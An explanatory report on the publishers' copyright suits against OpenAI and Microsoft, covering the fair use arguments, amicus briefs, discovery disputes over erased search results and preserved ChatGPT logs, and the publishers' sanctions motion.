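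The publishers replied on 23 October with a 76-page brief, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises. They argue that the chatbots have the same purpose as a newspaper, which is to deliver news to readers. They also rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court asked whether a copier had a good justification for using the particular work it copied. The publishers say OpenAI and Microsoft had none, because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to learn to generalise.

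That admission could help the publishers, since it suggests that OpenAI could have built a capable model without their work, but it doesn't establish that a model trained without news would be as good. According to Whitford (2026), in *US copyright owners seek fresh take on transformative fair use*, copyright owners do not deny that ChatGPT has many new uses, but argue that a new technology can still substitute for the works used to build it. They hope to win the first federal ruling that training a generative model is not transformative.

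**Market harm.** OpenAI makes a legal argument and a factual one. The legal argument rests on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the appeals court for New York approved Google's scanning of whole books for a search tool that showed short snippets. The court accepted that an author might lose a sale when a snippet gave a searcher the one fact he or she needed, but it did not count that loss because authors do not own facts. OpenAI says the publishers are complaining about the same kind of loss when their experts say ChatGPT satisfies "user demand for information".

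This is OpenAI's best argument on the fourth factor, and Stein must follow the Google decision. But a snippet shows a searcher that a book may be worth finding, while a chatbot can combine several articles into an answer that gives readers little reason to open any of them. Stein will have to decide whether that difference matters when the answer contains only facts.

OpenAI also argues that no harm has occurred:

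- **Regurgitation.** Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some on models the public cannot use. They extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of their clients' works, and on average under 4.4% of the text of those works.
- **Traffic.** OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, compared individual users' browsing and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites.
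- **Revenue.** The Times has more subscribers than ever, and passed its target of 12 million.
- **Age.** More than 95% of the Times works in the case date from before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds from before 1981. Few people looking for today's news would be content with those.

Even a 2.6% rate would amount to about a quarter of a million articles if it held across more than 10 million, although OpenAI says no ordinary user would prompt a model that way. The subscription figures are also weak evidence, since the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Goldfarb's study addresses that problem directly. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised the study but produced no empirical study of their own showing a loss of traffic.

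The publishers answer that OpenAI and Microsoft have the burden of proof on market harm. If so, gaps in the evidence count against the companies, and the publishers may not need a rival study. Under another theory, "market dilution", AI-written text can damage a market by flooding it, even if no single output copies a protected work. Several outside briefs dispute this theory, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

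OpenAI defends its web-browsing feature separately. When a user asks about something current, ChatGPT runs a search, picks relevant results, retrieves excerpts from some of the pages and writes an answer with links. OpenAI describes this process as research that extracts facts. It adds that for over 96% of the alleged copies, it received only a search snippet from Bing and never requested the article.

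As a fallback, OpenAI argues that it had an implied licence. It had announced how websites could block its browsing program through robots.txt, a file listing pages that automated visitors should avoid, and the Times waited almost a year to do so. The publishers respond that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. The licence argument covers only copies made before a publisher blocked the program. OpenAI's position on market harm is also weaker here than on training, because the feature retrieves current articles, which OpenAI cannot dismiss as old news.

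### Outside support and the wait for a ruling

The United States (2026) filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft in September. It warned that a "misunderstanding of fair use doctrine" could hold back scientific progress, and cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry. The government is not a party, and its view does not bind Stein. Its example shows that language models are useful, but gives little evidence of whether they needed newspaper articles to become useful.

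On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Hendrix lists the News/Media Alliance, the record industry's trade association, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the economist Joseph Stiglitz among the publishers' and authors' supporters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the American Library Association, the Authors Alliance and the image-generation company Midjourney backed OpenAI and Microsoft. The Wikimedia Foundation and the copyright scholars Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag supported neither side. The Creative Artists Agency also said it sought no specific outcome, but it argued that licences for AI training are workable. That helps the plaintiffs, because if companies can readily buy such licences, training without one deprives publishers of income.

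On 23 September OpenAI asked Stein's court to strike a study the plaintiffs had cited, because their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. OpenAI says the court granted the motion in October and the plaintiffs withdrew the study. It calls the study one of the plaintiffs' "key studies" but does not name it in that account, so its importance is hard to judge.

The authors' side finished its briefing in November. *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), which The Authors Guild published on 24 November, reports that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing and would rule after holding one.

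## Did OpenAI erase evidence, and what did each side have to hand over?

In November 2024 OpenAI erased search results that lawyers for the Times and the Daily News group had collected from its training data. The training data survived, and the lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. More seriously, the publishers later accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of ChatGPT conversations. Magistrate Judge Wang has ordered OpenAI to hand over 108 million other conversations but refused to make the Times disclose how it uses AI.

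### How the lawyers searched the training data

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for documents showing how much Times content was in the training datasets, and in what form. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the data under negotiated rules, and five months of talks followed. According to a later motion by the News Plaintiffs (2026), OpenAI told Wang at a September hearing that it did "not currently have tools" to search the datasets efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could examine the data on OpenAI's laptops. Wang questioned why it would be more efficient for the plaintiffs to search, but ordered the sandbox.

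That autumn OpenAI also agreed to provide two virtual machines, which are computers simulated by software on another computer. The publishers' lawyers and hired experts used them to search the training data for copies of the publishers' articles and to store their programs and results. *OpenAI accidentally deleted potential evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* describes a letter in which the lawyers said that they and the experts had spent more than 150 hours on this work since 1 November.

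### What OpenAI erased

On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased all the programs and search results on one of the two machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or the file names. On 19 November the lawyers learned that they could not use what OpenAI had recovered, and they wrote to Wang the next day. MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe* quotes their letter, which put the loss at "an entire week's worth" of work by experts and lawyers. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* later reported the loss as "weeks".

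The lost material was the programs the publishers' lawyers had run and the records of what those programs found. The erasure did not destroy the evidence of what OpenAI had copied, because OpenAI's datasets were still there. The lawyers could search them again, but the publishers lost time and money.

The file names and folders mattered because the publishers needed to know both whether OpenAI had copies of their articles and which models it trained on them. OpenAI used different datasets for different models, such as WebText for GPT-2 and WebText2 for GPT-3. If a recovered file lists 500 matching Times articles, and its name and folder identify the dataset, the lawyers can connect those articles to a particular model. Without the name and folder, the file shows only that OpenAI had the articles somewhere. The letter called the recovered data "unreliable" for this reason.

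OpenAI denied on 22 November that it had deleted any evidence. It said that the plaintiffs had asked for a configuration change to one machine, and that the change removed the folder structure and "some file names" from one hard drive meant only as a "temporary cache". OpenAI saw "no reason to think that any files were actually lost". Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024) summed up the dispute as whether OpenAI had deleted the evidence or only reformatted it, in which case the plaintiffs could rerun their searches.

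Both sides agree that OpenAI changed something on the machine and that the folder structure disappeared. They disagree about who caused the problem and how much it matters. OpenAI may be right that the plaintiffs asked for the change and kept their results in the wrong place, but that wouldn't explain why its engineers didn't copy the drive first. And if the lawyers could not tell which search had produced which file, they still had to repeat the work, even if every file survived.

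There are no reports that Wang or Stein ruled on who was to blame. In their letter, the lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of misconduct. They argued that the accident showed OpenAI was "in the best position to search its own datasets", and asked Wang to make it identify which of their clients' works it had used to train each GPT model. In their 2026 motion for sanctions, they raised this point again and asked that OpenAI pay for the time they and their experts had spent in the sandbox. That would presumably include the week of work they repeated, regardless of who caused the erasure.

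### The inspection protocol of March 2025

Four months after the erasure, Wang approved inspection rules that the parties had negotiated. The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re* (2025), which sets out these rules, covers only data held by Microsoft and used to "post-train" OpenAI's models, meaning to refine them after the main training. It does not apply to OpenAI's machines or mention the erasure.

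Under the protocol, Microsoft provides a secured laptop with search tools in a locked room. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts must give five days' notice, show photo identification and sign a log. They may install their own software if Microsoft approves it, and may ask for access to run a program continuously for several days. They cannot bring in phones or storage drives. They may write down statistics, such as the number of matches, but cannot copy the training data into their notes.

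To get a printout, they must save the passage with its file name, file path and line numbers. Microsoft then has seven business days to supply the printout or object. The protocol treats these details as necessary for identifying a passage, and the publishers lost the same kind of information in November.

The protocol mainly protects Microsoft's confidential data and does not require Microsoft to back up the plaintiffs' search results. But the plaintiffs can copy their notes onto a drive at the end of each day, under supervision, so they should lose less work in an accident like OpenAI's.

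### The Times's own use of AI

While the publishers were searching OpenAI's data, OpenAI asked for documents about the Times's use of other companies' AI tools, the newspaper's own AI products and its views on the technology, arguing that these were relevant to fair use. Microsoft made a similar request about the Times's attempts to build a generative AI system. It argued that any failures "would undermine its claims of harm".

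Wang denied OpenAI's request on 22 November 2024, the same day OpenAI answered the letter about the erasure. She reasoned that the case concerns whether the defendants infringed copyright by training on the Times's work, not whether AI is useful or whether the Times uses it. She compared OpenAI to a video game maker that is sued for infringement and demands to know which games the copyright owner's employees play. OpenAI objected, but Stein left her ruling in place on 30 May 2025.

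Her reasoning is strongest for ordinary newsroom use, because a newspaper can find a tool useful and still object to how its maker built it. This answers OpenAI's point that the Times used the company's technology for a Pulitzer-winning story. Microsoft's request was more relevant to the case, because the Times's own attempts to sell AI products could help show what market it had lost.

OpenAI kept pursuing the Times's own use of AI, and in the summer of 2025 it accused the newspaper of destroying logs of that use. The Times replied on 1 August that it was withholding the logs because they were irrelevant, according to MLex's *OpenAI 'dramatized' allegations of deleted chat logs, New York Times says* (2025). It admitted the "inadvertent deletion of a limited set" but said it had kept the "vast majority" of relevant logs. The accusation was awkward for the Times, which was then insisting that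 OpenAI preserve its users' deleted chats. But a party only has to preserve relevant evidence, and Wang had already sided with the Times on relevance.

### Saving chats that users had deleted

The largest evidence disputes concern output logs, OpenAI's stored records of users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers. In January 2024 OpenAI had called regurgitation "a rare bug". Users' real conversations are the best test of that claim, because the Times used its own prompts to get the outputs in its complaint.

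On 13 January 2025 the news plaintiffs asked Wang to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" and out of proportion to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025). At a conference on 22 January, Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve all the logs. She asked whether OpenAI could separate out the chats that users wanted to delete, or make them anonymous, according to Law360's *OpenAI*.

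The plaintiffs asked again, this time with information suggesting that OpenAI was deleting a significant number of conversations. On 13 May, Wang (2025), in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even when a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

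Three days later she refused to reconsider. Her second order, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), repeats a hypothetical she had put to the parties in January, in which a user finds a way around the Times paywall through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If people like that delete their chats more often than others, the surviving logs will understate infringement. She wrote that OpenAI had not answered this concern.

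OpenAI took the dispute to Stein on 3 June. OpenAI's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented", and said it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe. That is an easy standard to meet. Most deleted chats probably have nothing to do with newspapers, and neither judge cited data on how often infringers delete theirs. But OpenAI had to show that Wang had clearly erred, and nobody can check what a chat contained once it is erased.

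The Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep saving newly deleted data in October 2025, by agreement of the parties. The parties had narrowed that duty to exclude requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025). They also added a requirement to preserve data from a list of selected accounts.

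### Twenty million conversations

Preserving the logs did not give the publishers access to them. The Times wanted to search 120 million conversations and OpenAI offered 20 million, The Decoder reported. The parties went ahead with the smaller sample. It covers December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. The sample therefore could not be used to answer Wang's question about users who delete their chats.

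OpenAI spent months removing personal information from the sample, then objected to handing over all of it. In a letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) described an alternative in which it would search the logs itself and provide the ones that looked relevant. One method was n-gram matching, which looks for short runs of words that also appear in the publishers' articles. The alternative would have protected users whose chats had nothing to do with the case. But n-gram matching works best for word-for-word copying, and could miss a chat in which ChatGPT paraphrased an article well enough that the user had no need to read it. The publishers say such substitution harms their business.

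Wang had already ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce the whole sample. She found that users were protected because OpenAI had removed identifying information and a court order restricted who could see the logs. OpenAI asked her to reconsider, arguing that the plaintiffs had conceded that 99.99% of the logs were irrelevant.

The News Plaintiffs (2025) denied making any such concession. They cited OpenAI's own research suggesting that 14% to 24% of users ask ChatGPT about people, current events, products and recipes, all subjects that newspapers cover. They also accused OpenAI of changing its position on *Concord v. Anthropic*, another copyright case, in which the court had settled on a sample of five million chats. OpenAI's lawyer had called it the "most pertinent and relevant" case on the question in May, but by November OpenAI was arguing that it did not apply.

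On 2 December Wang again ruled for the publishers. OpenAI had to produce the logs within seven days of finishing de-identifying them, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Log Jam*. Wang agreed that the plaintiffs had conceded nothing, and she also ordered OpenAI to give the sample to the book authors. OpenAI (2025) took its objections to Stein, who rejected the privacy arguments in January 2026 (Pearl Cohen, *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, 2026).

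The sample later helped OpenAI. When OpenAI opposed the publishers' motion for summary judgment in October 2026, it relied on its expert's finding of only 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats. It also said the publishers' own experts had found "similarly tiny rates", in the words of PayAuthors. If OpenAI had provided only the chats that matched an article, it would have had a harder time proving how rare such chats were.

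### Another 88 million conversations and a journal

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. They had only recently come to light, according to *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to block regurgitation. This matters because a low rate of copying after the filter would show that the filter works, but would reveal little about what ChatGPT did before.

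Privacy was again the main obstacle. Wang told the parties to agree on a way to remove identifying information, in line with her rulings on the first 20 million, and left the details to a confidential settlement conference. She said she would explain her reasons more fully in a later opinion.

The same order granted the plaintiffs' request for the journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The journal had surfaced in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law says OpenAI had to hand over portions of it.

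Wang also criticised OpenAI's conduct at the deposition of Vincent Monaco, an employee it had chosen to testify on its behalf. She found that he "was not sufficiently or properly prepared" and that repeated objections had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She put off a decision on sanctions (court-imposed penalties) but ordered a second deposition.

### The request for sanctions

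The news plaintiffs had raised the issue of sanctions over the deleted chats by January 2026, when they also asked OpenAI to explain "the full scope of destroyed output log data", according to Ars Technica. On 9 July, after Monaco's second deposition, they filed a much broader motion that makes two main accusations.

**The plaintiffs say OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search.** In September 2024 OpenAI said it lacked tools to search its training data efficiently. In May 2025 it said it had no way to search a large set of output logs for specific content. The plaintiffs say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI could run both kinds of search and had already looked for their articles. If so, the sandbox and the work that OpenAI erased in November 2024 were largely unnecessary.

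The plaintiffs say OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, in some cases after the court ordered it to preserve them. They also say it skewed the sample of 20 million logs by replacing millions that they had chosen, and then redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable".

The lawyers were blunter in public than they had been about the erasure in 2024. The New York Times (2026) reported that Ian Crosby, the newspaper's lead lawyer, accused OpenAI of lying to the court, the public and the newspapers suing it. The motion does not seek sanctions against Microsoft.

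The public version of the motion redacts Monaco's most important answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether he described a tool that could search all the data or a narrower one that OpenAI used for particular jobs. The difference matters because OpenAI's earlier statements were about searching very large datasets efficiently. The plaintiffs also sought evidence on this point by asking for OpenAI's internal analyses of their content from after the lawsuits began. Wang denied the request, but they may ask again.

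The plaintiffs want the court to:

- bar OpenAI from using the 20 million sample for any purpose
- find that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" use and regurgitation of their articles
- stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise
- tell the jury about these findings
- make OpenAI pay their legal and expert costs for obtaining the evidence

Some of these sanctions would be much easier to get than others. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party carelessly loses electronic evidence it should have kept, a court can order steps to remedy the harm to the other side. The court can tell jurors to presume that the lost data was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. The plaintiffs say OpenAI must have intended to distort the evidence. They also rely on rules that let courts punish parties for disobeying orders, which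 do not always require proof of that intent.

Even the first request could affect the fair use dispute, because without the sample OpenAI could no longer cite the 24 verbatim outputs, its most direct evidence that ordinary users rarely receive copied articles. The second and third would settle the question in the publishers' favour, whatever the surviving logs contain. Such a severe penalty would be hard to justify unless the court accepts that OpenAI deliberately hid or destroyed the evidence.

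OpenAI opposed the motion on 14 August. It said the plaintiffs had mischaracterised events and were treating routine discovery practices as misconduct, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). No ruling had been reported by early December.
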